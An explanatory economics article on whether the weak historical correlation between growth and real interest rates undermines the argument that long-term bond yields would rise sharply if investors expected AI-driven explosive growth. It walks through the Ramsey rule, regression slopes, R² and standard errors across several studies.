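# Does a weak historical link between growth and interest rates matter if AI growth would be enormous?

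## What is the dispute about growth, AI and real interest rates?

A real interest rate is the return on a loan after inflation. If a bond pays 5 percent a year while prices rise by 3 percent, the real rate is roughly 2 percent. Standard economic theory holds that real rates are higher when people expect the economy to grow faster. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish applied this idea to AI in a January 2023 post on the Effective Altruism Forum. They argued that if investors expected AI to raise growth to something like 30 percent a year, long-term real rates would be far higher than they are, so low rates are evidence that such AI is not close. Critics answer that growth and real rates have been only loosely linked in the past, so rates are weak evidence of the growth investors expect.

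### Real yields and inflation-linked bonds

A bond's real yield is the annual return after inflation that a buyer earns by holding it to maturity. Most government bonds promise fixed sums of money, so their yields include compensation for the inflation that buyers expect. Nobody can observe that expectation directly, so anyone who wants to know the real yield has to estimate it. The price of an inflation-linked bond shows the real yield almost directly. In the American version, Treasury Inflation-Protected Securities (TIPS), interest and principal payments adjust for changes in consumer prices, as Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) explain in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r\*?* For example, if prices rise by 3 percent in a year, the principal of a $1,000 bond with a 2 percent coupon grows to $1,030, and the year's interest is 2 percent of that larger sum, or about $20.60.

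Inflation-linked bonds have several known flaws as a measure of real interest rates. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023), the paper by Chow, Halperin and Mazlish that grew out of the 2023 post, notes that their yields include a premium for uncertainty about the future path of rates, that they are harder to trade than ordinary bonds, and that they carry a floor that protects the holder against deflation. The record is also short, since the United States began issuing these bonds only in 1997, British data start in 1985, and many countries have never issued any. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish think the distortions are probably modest, and smaller than the errors that come from estimating expected inflation. The distortions also matter less than usual here, because an error of a full percentage point would undermine most work on interest rates but would barely affect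 a prediction that yields should rise by ten points or more.

### Why expected growth should raise the real rate

In the theory, people can gain by moving some spending from their rich years to their poor ones, which economists call consumption smoothing. They gain because marginal utility, the value a person puts on one more unit of consumption, normally falls as the person gets richer. An extra $100 means more to a medical student than to the surgeon she will become, so she borrows against her future income. Her borrowing changes nothing in the wider market if only she expects to be rich. But if everyone expects to be much richer in ten years, everyone wants to borrow or at least save less, and hardly anyone wants to lend. The real interest rate then has to rise until enough people are willing to save.

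A short calculation turns this into a number. Someone who gives up one unit of consumption today and lends it at the real rate r loses today's marginal utility. Next year she gets back 1 + r units, each worth next year's marginal utility, and she marks that gain down for impatience at a rate ρ (rho). She goes on adjusting her saving until the loss and the gain are equal. Let her consumption grow at the rate g, and let γ (gamma) stand for how fast marginal utility falls as consumption grows, so that with γ = 1 a doubling of consumption halves it. The balance then requires 1 + r = (1 + ρ)(1 + g)^γ, which for ordinary growth rates is very close to

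r = ρ + γg

This is the Ramsey rule. γ is also its slope, so the real rate rises by γ percentage points when expected annual growth rises by one point.

Chow and colleagues give an example with ρ at 1 percent and γ at 1, in which growth of 2 percent a year implies a real rate of 3 percent and growth of 30 percent implies about 31 percent (31.3 by the exact formula). The second rate is so high because people would become much richer. Ten years of growth at 2 percent would raise consumption by about a fifth, while ten years at 30 percent would multiply it by almost fourteen. With γ = 1, an extra dollar at the end of those ten years of faster growth would be worth about a fourteenth of what it is worth today, so nobody who was sure of that growth would lend at 3 percent.

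Economists disagree about γ. According to Chow and colleagues, its inverse, the elasticity of intertemporal substitution, is usually set between about 0.2 and 2, which puts γ between about 0.5 and 5. With 30 percent growth, the rule gives a real rate of 16 percent if γ is 0.5 and an absurd-looking 151 percent if γ is 5. The 2023 post and the paper use σ differently. In the post, the rule is r = ρ + σg, so σ is γ, while in the paper it is r = ρ + (1/σ)g, so σ is the inverse of γ. A σ of 2 in the post therefore means the same as a σ of 0.5 in the paper. The two versions match in the main example because both set σ to 1.

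Interest rates depend on borrowing as well as saving. Faster growth should also make firms want to borrow more, since new technology creates profitable investments. Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, made both points in a February 2026 speech that Christensen and Rudebusch quote. He said that AI would raise business investment and that households expecting higher wages might save less, both of which would push rates up.

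### The 2023 argument

Chow and colleagues define transformative AI as AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial or agricultural revolution did. In their account, aligned AI serves human purposes and causes explosive growth, while unaligned AI causes human extinction. They use the definition of explosive growth from a 2021 report by Tom Davidson, which is growth in world output of at least 30 percent a year, roughly ten times the normal pace. They argue that both prospects would raise real rates today. Explosive growth would do so through g, and extinction through ρ, since people have no reason to save for a future in which they will be dead. The historical record of growth and interest rates is relevant only to the effect of explosive growth.

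Long-term real interest rates were low at the time. The US 30-year real yield averaged 0.7 percent in 2022. It was still below zero in March and ended the year at 1.6 percent. In autumn 2021, the British government sold a 50-year inflation-linked bond at a real rate of −2.4 percent, so buyers accepted a loss of purchasing power every year for half a century. Chow and colleagues saw two possible interpretations. If investors as a group are good at forecasting, transformative AI is probably not coming within the next few decades and very probably not within ten years. If they are badly wrong, anyone who knows better can profit by betting that real rates will rise.

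Long bonds suit this purpose because their yields depend on how rich people expect to be by the time the bond pays out, so the growth does not have to start soon to affect them. Suppose everyone knew that growth would stay at 2 percent for twenty years and then run at 30 percent for ten. Growth would average about 11 percent over the thirty years, and the Ramsey rule with the same ρ and γ would put the 30-year real yield near 12 percent. The authors argue that share prices are a poorer gauge because the net effect on them could go either way. Explosive growth would raise future profits but also the interest rate at which investors discount them, and extinction would make shares worthless.

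All these figures assume investors are certain that explosive growth will arrive. If they gave it only some chance, they would push yields up by less. No one in the debate offers the 31 percent as a forecast of what yields should be now.

Yields have risen since the post appeared, and the dispute continues. In a podcast interview recorded in March 2026, the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), Halperin put the 30-year real yield at 2.75 percent. He said this was the highest in 20 or 25 years but still within the normal range, and far below what it would be if markets shared the expectations common in San Francisco. He and his co-authors issued a new version of their paper in June 2026.

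### The objection

The argument depends on investors forecasting well and on their growth forecasts showing up in real yields. The objection about history concerns the second requirement. Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, note that several earlier studies, which mostly used shorter-term interest rates or other ways of estimating expected inflation, found a modest or even negative relationship between growth and real rates. Chow and colleagues find a positive relationship using inflation-linked bonds and long-range surveys, but concede that expected growth accounts for only a small part of the variation in rates.

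Economists usually list ageing populations, longer retirements, government debt and savings from emerging economies among the other things that move real rates, but they struggle to say how much each one matters. Many estimates of the American natural rate of interest, the short-term real rate that would prevail once temporary disturbances had passed, have risen by about one percentage point since 2020. Christensen and Rudebusch looked at how this rate moved around news about government budgets, AI and monetary policy. They could trace little of the rise to any of the three, and they call the rise a puzzle. Economists' inability to explain a one-point move gives sceptics a fair reason to doubt a formula that predicts a move of 28 points.

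Policymakers disagree about whether AI will raise or lower real interest rates. Barr expects AI to raise the natural rate and has already lifted his own estimate modestly. Kevin Warsh, the Federal Reserve chair, and Stephen Miran, a former governor, argue instead that AI expands what the economy can produce and holds down costs, which would let the central bank keep real rates lower for some time without overheating the economy.

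### The difference in scale

Chow and colleagues anticipated the objection in their first post. They granted that many other forces had been acting on real rates, but replied that a jump in growth to 30 percent or more would "drown out the impact of any other factors". The rise in real yields equals the slope times the change in expected growth. The argument works only if the slope is above zero, but even a small slope produces a large rise when the change in growth is large enough. If the true slope were a quarter of the textbook value, 28 extra points of growth would still add seven points to real yields.

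Recent changes in growth have been far smaller than the AI scenarios imply. Halperin describes American growth as 2 or 3 percent a year now and about 4 percent in the boom of the late 1990s. Digital Watch's *World Bank says AI may reshape global growth trajectory* (2026) gives the World Bank's estimates of global potential growth, the pace that economies can sustain: 3.6 percent a year in the 2000s, 2.8 percent in the 2010s and a projected 2.2 percent in this decade. That slowdown, which worries the Bank, is 1.4 percentage points over two decades. Going from 2 percent to the 20 or 30 percent of the AI scenarios would add 18 to 28 points.

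| Expected growth per year | Comparison | Real rate by the Ramsey rule (ρ = 1%, γ = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | Rich-country growth in ordinary times | 3% |
| 4% | United States, late 1990s | 5% |
| 10% | A third of the explosive-growth threshold | 11% |
| 20% | Lower AI scenario | 21% |
| 30% | Explosive growth | 31% |

The predicted real rates in the first two rows differ by two percentage points, which demographic change or a swing in global saving could plausibly offset. Halperin accepts this, and said in the Mercatus Center interview that 5 percent growth would be astounding but hard to detect from interest rates, whereas growth of 10 percent or more would certainly push them up a lot. On this view, the bond market is a decent indicator of an economic revolution, though a poor one when growth is merely good for a decade.

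But the scale of the change also gives critics a second objection. The historical estimates come from years in which growth stayed within a few points of normal, and the relationship between growth and real rates may be different when the change is ten times larger. Chow and colleagues themselves warned that a forecast based on past data assumes a straight-line relationship, which may be unreasonable for a change as large as the one transformative AI would bring. This was one of their reasons for turning from the data to a theoretical model.

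Real yields could respond to AI growth more or less strongly than the historical regressions suggest. Noise and competing forces may have hidden a steep slope in the historical data, which would mean a stronger response. The response would be weaker if the slope flattens at high growth. This could happen because new products keep extra consumption valuable, most of the gains go to a few people, or the same technology that could make people rich also makes the future more frightening. The inflation-linked bonds in the original data cannot settle the question by themselves, since their real yields never rose above 5 percent.

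## How weak is the historical link between growth and real rates?

The strength of the link depends a lot on which interest rate one measures. With short-term rates, the link is so unreliable that leaving out a single business cycle can change its sign. With ten-year inflation-linked bonds, the estimates show real yields rising by an average of about half a percentage point when expected annual growth rises by one point. Even in the best-fitting of those estimates, expected growth accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in yields.

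Researchers measure the link in different ways. A correlation runs from −1 to +1 and is positive if growth and real rates tend to be high at the same times. R² is the share of the variation in real rates that a regression on growth accounts for, so an R² of 0.1 means that growth does not account for nine-tenths of the variation. The main sceptical studies give correlations, while Chow and colleagues give slopes.

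### Short-term rates and business cycles

*The Equilibrium Real Funds Rate* (Hamilton, Harris and colleagues, 2015) tested the relationship between trend growth and real interest rates and called it "much more tenuous than widely believed". In early 2015, the Federal Reserve had kept its policy rate near zero for six years. Economists disagreed about where it would eventually settle, and many tied the answer to the economy's trend growth.

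They measured the real rate as the short-term policy rate minus expected inflation. To estimate expected inflation for each year, they fitted an equation to the previous thirty years that predicts inflation from the prior year's inflation, then used it to forecast the year ahead. This gave annual real rates for 17 countries, in some cases going back to the nineteenth century. A similar method gave quarterly American rates from 1958.

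They then averaged GDP growth and the real rate from each peak of the American business cycle to the next. Between the peaks of 2001 and 2007, for example, growth averaged 2.5 percent a year and the real rate 0.45 percent. They also calculated ten-year averages. Two of the four main correlations were positive and two were negative, and leaving out a few observations changed the sign of all four.

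| American data | Correlation of growth and real rate | Observations left out | Correlation without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 business cycles, quarterly data | −0.40 | The cycle ending in 1981 | +0.32 |
| 29 business cycles, annual data | +0.23 | The cycles ending in 1920 and 1948 | −0.23 |
| Ten-year averages, quarterly data | +0.39 | Years after 2007 | −0.19 |
| Ten-year averages, annual data | −0.25 | 1930 to 1950 | +0.31 |

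The cycle that ended in 1981 is a poor test of the theory. It lasted little more than a year, and the Federal Reserve was holding rates very high to bring inflation down. Growth was slow largely because rates were high, whereas in the theory growth affects rates. The world wars also distort the annual data, because inflation pushed real rates far below zero while output first boomed and then shrank.

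But these are arguments after the fact. Hamilton and colleagues acknowledge that they chose which observations to drop by looking at the plots, and someone with no prior belief in the theory could fairly conclude that there is little evidence for it. The positive correlation without the 1981 cycle is also fragile. It fell from +0.32 to −0.01 when they replaced actual GDP with an official estimate of potential output.

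International data gave slightly more support for a link. Across rich countries, average growth and average real rates were positively correlated in all four periods studied, which lasted from 10 to 40 years and all ended in 2014. But without Australia, the correlation over the thirty years from 1984 was negative.

The study examined only the sign of the relationship between growth and real rates, and explicitly did not try to interpret its size. Its correlations therefore can't be used to estimate how much real rates would change in response to an AI-sized change in growth.

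They also explain that they used GDP, although the theory is about consumption, because the consumption version has a bad record. If consumption per person grows by 2 percent a year, impatience is 4 percent and γ is 1, the Ramsey rule puts the safe real rate at 6 percent, three times the 2 percent that most economists considered normal before the 2008 crisis. Economists call this the risk-free rate puzzle. A formula can get the level of rates wrong and still be right about how much they change with growth, but this failure is a good reason not to take the formula's other numbers on trust.

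Hamilton and colleagues call the theoretical case for a link very strong, and they accept that one could read the better samples as modest evidence for it. They think other forces have obscured the link, including changes in people's patience, financial regulation, inflation, asset bubbles and the slow recoveries that follow crises.

### Productivity and the workforce

One of those authors, Kenneth West, later studied a longer list of possible influences on real rates in *Some Evidence on Secular Drivers of U.S. Safe Real Rates* (Lunsford and West, 2018). The paper compares the American short-term real rate with more than thirty possible influences, using annual data that mostly run from 1890 to 2016. Its method isolates slow movements over decades, so ordinary booms and recessions have little effect on the results.

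Growth in hours worked had a positive long-run correlation with real rates, as theory predicts. Some measures of the population's age also fit the theory, with real rates lower when more people were between 40 and 64, the ages at which they save most. But growth in total factor productivity, the part of output growth that extra labour and capital do not account for, had a negative correlation with real rates. GDP growth reflects both hours and productivity, and its correlation with real rates was positive from 1950 to 2016 but not over the whole period.

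It would be natural to expect the opposite for productivity, and this is probably the most awkward historical result for the AI argument.

AI would raise growth by making economies more productive, not by enlarging the human workforce. If past real rates followed workforce growth rather than productivity growth, a positive correlation between real rates and GDP growth is little evidence of how AI would affect rates. The regressions by Chow and colleagues do not show which of the two rates followed, because they use forecasts of total GDP and total consumption, which also rise with population.

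This finding is limited because Lunsford and West compared real rates with one variable at a time. The theory predicts that real rates rise with productivity growth only if other influences stay the same, but those influences changed. In the middle of the twentieth century, for instance, American productivity grew quickly while war finance and regulation held interest rates down. That alone could produce a negative correlation even if faster productivity growth tends to raise rates. Lunsford and West conclude that more than a century of data is not enough to narrow the list of causes to one or two main ones.

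### Several centuries of long-term rates

Andrews and Farboodi count two more studies among those that found a modest or negative relationship. One is a 2017 paper by Claudio Borio and co-authors for the Bank for International Settlements. The other, by Kenneth Rogoff, Barbara Rossi and Paul Schmelzing, appeared in 2024 and covers long-maturity real rates from 1311 to 2022, so the objection that short-term rates are the wrong measure does not apply to it.

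Schmelzing's 2019 archival work found that real rates had declined steadily over the centuries. This seems to count against the theory that faster growth raises real rates, because the industrial revolution raised growth roughly tenfold over the same period. Chow and colleagues reply that lending to governments used to be risky, so part of the decline probably reflects a falling risk of default. They point out that Schmelzing's real rates jump during the Napoleonic wars, when lenders had good reason to fear default. People may also have become more patient, which would lower real rates.

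The tenfold acceleration is also a weaker test of the link than it seems. Annual growth started so low that it rose by only one or two percentage points, over generations. If real rates rise by half a point for each extra point of growth, that would have raised them by a point or less, and a gradual fall in default risk could easily have hidden the increase.

### Ten-year yields and ten-year forecasts

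Chow and colleagues changed almost every part of the design. They compared ten-year real interest rates with the growth that professional forecasters expected over the next ten years. The forecasts, from the survey firm Consensus Economics, cover 89 countries over about three decades. For 14 countries, the real yields come from inflation-linked bonds. For the wider group, the researchers subtracted the forecasters' ten-year inflation forecast from the yields on ordinary ten-year bonds. In both cases they also subtracted an estimate of default risk.

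The coefficients below come from the November 2023 version of their paper. The December 2024 version, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and real interest rates*, still claims that higher growth expectations cause higher long-term real rates. Andrews and Farboodi report that the June 2026 version finds that real rates are positively correlated with both expected and realised growth.

Each cell in the table gives the slope, its standard error in brackets and the R². The true slope will usually lie within two standard errors of the estimate, if the statistical assumptions hold.

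| Comparison | Linked bonds, GDP growth | Linked bonds, consumption growth | Ordinary bonds, GDP growth | Ordinary bonds, consumption growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levels | 0.60 (0.08), R² 0.21 | 0.65 (0.07), R² 0.27 | 0.19 (0.04), R² 0.01 | 0.19 (0.04), R² 0.01 |
| Changes between surveys | 0.99 (0.26), R² 0.06 | 0.50 (0.22), R² 0.02 | 0.42 (0.12), R² 0.01 | 0.23 (0.09), R² 0.01 |
| Two-year changes | 0.41 (0.15), R² 0.03 | 0.44 (0.15), R² 0.05 | 0.33 (0.16), R² 0.01 | 0.28 (0.15), R² 0.02 |
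| Five-year changes | 0.40 (0.18), R² 0.03 | 0.63 (0.14), R² 0.10 | 0.89 (0.22), R² 0.04 | 0.82 (0.21), R² 0.08 |

All sixteen slopes are positive, ranging from about 0.2 to 1. The headline average of 0.53 matches the average slope from the twelve regressions in changes. Including the four regressions in levels lowers the average to 0.50.

Chow and colleagues trust regressions in changes more than regressions in levels. A regression in levels partly compares countries with one another, so anything that keeps Brazil's yields above Japan's can affect the slope. Using changes within each country removes such fixed differences. It also reduces the effect of shared trends. Real yields and growth forecasts both drifted down for much of the period before the pandemic, and two series that share a trend will look related even if neither affects the other. Five-year changes still contain some of that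 drift, but changes between consecutive surveys contain very little, and their slopes are positive too.

One reason to be cautious about the size of these slopes is that, in levels, the slope for ordinary bonds is only a third of the slope for inflation-linked bonds. The paper attributes much of this gap to noise in the inflation forecasts and default adjustments, especially for emerging markets. Noise explains the low R², but random errors in the measured real rate would scatter the points without flattening the line. A flatter line would require errors that are correlated with expected growth, or a slope that differs between rich and emerging economies.

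A more serious problem is that the adjustment for default risk is too large. The authors estimate this risk from the price of credit default swaps, which insure a lender against a government's failure to pay. Suppose this insurance costs 1 percent a year for ten years and, as the authors assume, lenders would recover 60 percent of their money after a default. The authors' formula then gives a 22 percent chance of default over the decade, or a little over 2 percent a year, and they subtract that annual chance from the yield. But a lender who would lose only 40 percent in a default needs roughly 1 percent a year to cover the risk, so the adjustment is about twice as large as it should be.

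An oversized adjustment for default risk could bias the slope upwards, because bad news about a country tends to lower growth forecasts and raise the price of default insurance together. The adjustment would then push the measured safe rate down just as expected growth falls, creating a positive slope even if the true one is zero. The authors also tried subtracting only the price of the insurance, and the results stayed statistically significant in the same direction, so the sign does not depend on the formula, though the size might. They add that some adjustment for default is essential to the results.

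The standard errors may also be too small. They account for the persistence of yields and forecasts over time, but not for the tendency of bond yields in different countries to move together. Because of that tendency, the 418 observations from 14 countries contain less information than 418 independent observations would.

To keep crises from dominating the results, the authors also dropped observations in which expected GDP growth moved by more than half a percentage point between consecutive surveys, or real rates by more than three points. They report that the slopes keep their signs, and mostly stay significant, if those observations are included. But the exclusion matters more for AI than for ordinary purposes, because the main estimates leave out the largest sudden changes in expected growth, which are the closest thing in the data to news of an AI boom.

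The paper also finds that high real yields were generally followed by fast growth over the next ten, fifteen and twenty years in the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada. Taken "far too seriously", in the paper's words, the fitted line predicts average American growth of 2.6 percent over the decade after 2022, from a ten-year real yield of 1.6 percent at the end of that year, and British growth of 0.7 percent, from a yield of −0.2 percent. The scatter plots make the sample look much larger than it is, because the growth periods overlap. The British record, the longest of the four, contains only three separate complete decades.

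None of this proves that growth expectations cause the changes in yields. A financial crisis, for example, can lower growth forecasts and also send investors rushing into safe bonds, which would lower yields for a different reason. Chow and colleagues planned to address this with news about valuable patents, which should raise expected growth without affecting bonds in other ways. That test was still unfinished in the November 2023 version of their paper.

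### Why the results differ

Monetary policy is probably the biggest reason why the measured link with growth differs between short-term and long-term real rates. A central bank can raise the short-term real rate because prices and wages adjust slowly. Households and firms then spend less, so high real rates cause low growth over a year or two. In theory, high expected growth causes high real rates over a decade or more, after prices have adjusted. Data on short-term rates mix these opposite effects, and the 1981 cycle shows how much one episode of tight money can affect the results.

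Using long-term yields reduces this problem but may not remove it. Nagel (2026), in *Leaning Against Inflation Experiences*, argues that people base their inflation expectations on the inflation they have lived through, and that the central bank's response to those expectations can move real rates for long periods. In his account, long-term real rates move with these expectations about as much as short-term rates do. If he is right, some of the movement in ten-year yields also comes from monetary policy rather than growth.

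The studies also disagree about how to measure expected inflation. Chow and colleagues criticise forecasts based on past inflation. They point to September 2023, when American inflation over the previous year was 3.7 percent. A simple extrapolation would have predicted the same rate for the next year, but professional forecasters expected 2.7 percent. A one-point error matters when real rates vary by only a few points. The criticism is strongest for long-term bonds, whose real yields depend on inflation over many years. A short-term rate requires a forecast for only the next few months, and Hamilton and colleagues' quarterly forecasts had a correlation of 0.95 with the inflation that followed.

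Growth poses a similar difficulty because the Ramsey rule is about the growth people expect, while the sceptical studies mostly use the growth that happened. The two can differ for years. Lenders setting interest rates in 2006 did not anticipate the financial crisis, so the weak growth of the next few years is a poor guide to what they expected. Surveys of professional forecasters measure expectations directly, but forecasters may not share the views of the investors who set bond prices.

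Inflation-linked bonds also introduce errors, because their yields include premiums for risk and poor liquidity that change over time, as Christensen and Rudebusch warn. In the panic of late 2008, yields on American linked bonds jumped because there were few buyers, even as the outlook for growth worsened. Episodes like that would make the measured slope too low, so not all the known errors favour Chow and colleagues.

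Chow and colleagues changed the maturity, the inflation forecast and the measure of growth all at once, so it is hard to say how much each difference contributes. Their table suggests that the choice of bond explains only part of the difference in results. Compared with inflation-linked bonds, ordinary bonds give much flatter slopes in levels but steeper ones in five-year changes. A study that started from the Hamilton data and changed one thing at a time would help separate their effects.

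### How far apart the two sides are

The two sides disagree less about how well growth explains real rates than their conclusions suggest. Hamilton and colleagues' positive correlations are about 0.3, which is equivalent to an R² of about 0.1 in a one-variable regression. Chow and colleagues' highest R² from changes in yields is also about 0.1, and they accept that much else moves real rates. Economists in general still consider growth part of the explanation. Christensen and Rudebusch, for example, list slower productivity growth among the usual causes of the long fall in real rates before the pandemic.

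The remaining dispute is over whether the slope is reliably positive and how large it is. For long-term yields, the evidence favours a positive slope, but its size is much less certain.

The average of 0.53 is about half the textbook value of 1 that Chow and colleagues use in their main example. They put little weight on any single estimate.

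## Does a weak correlation mean a small effect on yields?

A weak correlation does not by itself mean a small effect on yields. A weak historical link may mean that growth accounts for little of the variation in real yields (a low R²), that yields rise only slightly when expected growth rises by a percentage point (a small slope), or that the relationship is positive in some samples and negative in others (an unstable sign). A low R² is compatible with an effect of any size. A small slope still produces a large rise in yields if growth goes up by 28 percentage points. An unstable sign is a bigger problem for the AI argument, because if the slope might be negative, a large rise in growth might cause a large fall in yields.

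### A low R² alongside a large effect

Imagine an economy in which the slope is exactly 1, so each extra point of expected growth adds a point to real yields. Expected growth varies by about 0.5 points around its average. Everything else that affects yields, such as ageing or government debt, moves them by about 1.5 points and has nothing to do with growth. These figures are standard deviations, the usual measure of how far a quantity strays from its average, and R² compares their squares:

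R² = (1 × 0.5)² / [(1 × 0.5)² + 1.5²] = 0.25 / 2.50 = 0.10

That equals a correlation of about 0.32, close to the positive correlations in Hamilton and colleagues' work. So an economy that followed the textbook rule exactly could produce a correlation as weak as those in the real data.

If expected growth in this economy then rose from 2 to 30 percent, real yields would rise by 28 percentage points. To cancel that, the other influences would have to push yields down by almost nineteen times their usual amount. R² was low only because growth had barely moved. If expected growth had varied by 5 points instead of 0.5, with the same slope and the same other influences, R² would have been 0.92.

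The same R² can also go with a small effect. With a slope of 0.1 and other influences that move yields by only 0.15 points, R² is again 0.10, but 28 points of growth add 2.8 points to yields. So we can't tell from a low R² whether the effect of AI growth would be small or large.

Chow and colleagues' claim that explosive growth would outweigh all other influences rests on this arithmetic, which assumes that those influences keep their usual size. AI might change some of them too, for instance by making the future less certain, and an influence that increases with growth is much harder to outweigh than one that stays at 1.5 points.

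### Multiplying small slopes

The table below multiplies several slopes by the two AI scenarios. It assumes investors are certain of the growth and that the growth lasts for the bond's whole life.

| Slope | Where it comes from | Growth rises from 2% to 20% | Growth rises from 2% to 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.07 | Chosen to give about two points | +1.3 points | +2.0 points |
| 0.19 | Chow and colleagues' lowest estimate | +3.4 points | +5.3 points |
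| 0.53 | Chow and colleagues' average | +9.5 points | +14.8 points |
| 1 | Textbook example | +18 points | +28 points |

Under even the lowest of the sixteen estimates, real yields would rise by more than 5 percentage points if growth reached 30 percent. The inflation-linked yields in the 2023 post never exceeded 5 percent, so adding that much to ordinary yields would push them above any in those data. At the average slope, a bond that would otherwise yield 2 percent would yield nearly 17 percent.

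A slope of 0.07 is a useful threshold. At that slope, a one-point rise in growth, which would be a large improvement for most countries, would raise yields by less than a tenth of a point, too little for any study of ordinary growth to detect. But explosive growth would still raise yields by two points, twice the unexplained rise in the American natural rate that Christensen and Rudebusch call a puzzle.

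A rise of about two points is the smallest that would be of much use as a signal, and yields rise less if the growth comes late. If growth is explosive only in the last ten years of a 30-year bond's life, average growth and the yield rise by about a third as much as they would if it were explosive throughout. A slope of 0.53 would then add about 5 points to the yield, which would still be hard to miss, but a slope of 0.19 would add less than 2, which investors could easily attribute to government borrowing.

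Extrapolating the change in yields also avoids a problem with the level of rates in the regressions. The fitted lines of Chow and colleagues imply a real rate of about −2 percent when expected growth is zero. Under the Ramsey rule, this rate should equal impatience, which they set at +1 percent in their example. Their oversized adjustment for default risk may partly explain the gap. The calculation above starts from current yields and uses only the slope, so an error in the level doesn't affect the result.

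### Carrying the standard errors to 28 points

A standard error of 0.15 in the slope means an error of 0.15 points in the predicted yield when growth changes by one point, but 4.2 points when growth changes by 28. The error from other influences on yields stays the same size. Uncertainty about the slope therefore matters far more for a prediction about explosive growth than the scatter that makes R² low.

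| Bonds, growth measure and comparison | Slope (standard error) | Rise in yield for 28 points of growth | Range within two standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linked, GDP, changes between surveys | 0.99 (0.26) | 27.7 points | 13.2 to 42.3 |
| Linked, consumption, five-year changes | 0.63 (0.14) | 17.6 points | 9.8 to 25.5 |
| Linked, GDP, two-year changes | 0.41 (0.15) | 11.5 points | 3.1 to 19.9 |
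| Linked, GDP, five-year changes | 0.40 (0.18) | 11.2 points | 1.1 to 21.3 |
| Ordinary, consumption, two-year changes | 0.28 (0.15) | 7.8 points | −0.6 to 16.2 |
| Ordinary, GDP, levels | 0.19 (0.04) | 5.3 points | 3.1 to 7.6 |

Most of these ranges lie well above zero, which favours the AI argument, but they are very wide. The estimate from five-year changes in GDP forecasts is compatible with a rise in yields of anywhere from one point, which few people would notice, to 21 points, which would severely damage the bond market.

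The estimates also differ by more than their standard errors suggest. The range for ordinary bonds in levels ends at 7.6 points, while the range for linked bonds between surveys starts at 13.2. A gap this large would be very unlikely if both regressions measured the same thing and the standard errors were right. This suggests that the choice of bonds, countries and method adds uncertainty that no single standard error includes.

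Averaging the estimates does not remove this problem. The 0.53 average comes from twelve regressions that use overlapping data for the same countries, so it is much less precise than an average of twelve independent studies. If the true standard errors were twice the published ones because yields in different countries move together, only two of the twelve slopes estimated from changes would still be more than two standard errors above zero. The existing regressions are therefore decent evidence that the slope for long-term yields is positive, but they provide little evidence about whether explosive growth would raise yields by 5 percentage points or 25.

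### Errors in expected growth

The regressions need to know what investors expect, but they use what professional forecasters told a survey. Random errors in this measure make the estimated slope too low. When a forecast rises because of an error, yields have no reason to respond, so the regression mixes real changes in expectations with false ones and finds a weaker average response. For purely random errors the formula is

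estimated slope = true slope × (variance of true expectations) / (variance of true expectations + variance of errors)

If the errors vary as much as the true expectations, the estimated slope is half the true slope. A true slope of 1, the textbook value, would then produce an estimate of 0.5, almost exactly the average that Chow and colleagues found. Nobody knows how large the errors are, so this match doesn't show that the true slope is 1, but we can't rule it out from the data.

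Random errors in yields, by contrast, lower R² but don't flatten the slope. A noisy measure of real rates therefore does less damage to a prediction about AI than a noisy measure of expected growth does.

Comparing changes over short and long periods partly tests whether forecast error is flattening the slopes. A forecaster's random error in one survey has usually gone by the next, whereas real changes in the outlook build up over the years. Changes over longer periods should therefore contain proportionally less error and give steeper slopes. With ordinary bonds, the slopes do steepen, from 0.42 between surveys to 0.89 over five years for GDP forecasts, and from 0.23 to 0.82 for consumption forecasts. With linked bonds, the consumption slope rises only from 0.50 to 0.63, and the GDP slope falls from 0.99 to 0.40. Chow and colleagues regard five-year changes in expected consumption as the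 least noisy version of the relationship, and are somewhat encouraged that it has the highest R² of the regressions in changes. Taken together, the four comparisons are suggestive at best.

Survey errors may not be random, however. Professional forecasters might be slow to change their ten-year predictions, perhaps because they gain little from making a dramatic long-range forecast. If investors raised their own growth expectations by one point whenever forecasters raised theirs by half a point, yields would seem twice as sensitive to growth as they are, so a true slope of 0.5 would be measured as 1. Random error has the opposite effect, and the published regressions don't show which bias is larger.

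### Predicting growth from yields

The slope also depends on which variable is being predicted. Most of Chow and colleagues' regressions predict yields from growth forecasts, but the line they fitted to data from four countries predicts later growth from yields. Their predictions for America and Britain imply that growth on that line rises by just over one percentage point for each percentage point of yield.

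The line that best predicts growth from yields differs from the line that best predicts yields from growth, so we can't reverse the first to find what yield would go with growth of 30 percent. Reversing it would give 27 or 28 percent, which is close to the 31 percent from the Ramsey rule but isn't a valid estimate.

In the imaginary economy, an extra point of expected growth raises yields by one point. But when yields rise by one point, the best guess is that expected growth has risen by only 0.1 points, because most movements in yields have other causes. Inverting that 0.1 slope would wrongly suggest that a point of growth adds ten points to yields, and that explosive growth would add 280. The two slopes multiplied together always equal R², so inverting one is more misleading when the fit is worse.

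The same correction applies to the four-country line. If its R² were 0.5, the proper slope for predicting yields would be about 0.47, and 28 extra points of growth would add about 13 points to yields instead of 26 or 27. If its R² were 0.25, the same growth would add less than 7 points. Chow and colleagues did no formal statistical tests on this line, and the overlapping decades probably make it appear to fit better than it does.

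Running the regression in both directions can still give a range for the true slope. If the only problems are random errors in the growth measure and other influences on yields that are unrelated to growth, regressing yields on growth gives a slope that is too low, while regressing growth on yields and inverting the slope gives one that is too high. For inflation-linked bonds and GDP forecasts in levels, the first slope is 0.60 and R² is 0.21, so the upper limit is 0.60 divided by 0.21, or about 2.9. Under those assumptions, explosive growth would raise yields by between 17 and 80 percentage points.

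Under these assumptions, then, a low R² means that the true slope could be much steeper than the estimate. It is not a reason to think the slope is flatter, although sceptics usually treat it as one. However, the assumptions are generous. Both limits on the slope could be too high if yields and growth forecasts share trends for unrelated reasons, or if forecasters are slow to update.

### Estimating γ from consumption

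Economists have also estimated γ from people's spending for decades. In the theory, a high real interest rate leads people to consume less now and more later, so their consumption grows faster. The size of this response is the elasticity of intertemporal substitution, which is 1 divided by γ. People who strongly dislike swings in their consumption respond little to interest rates and have a large γ.

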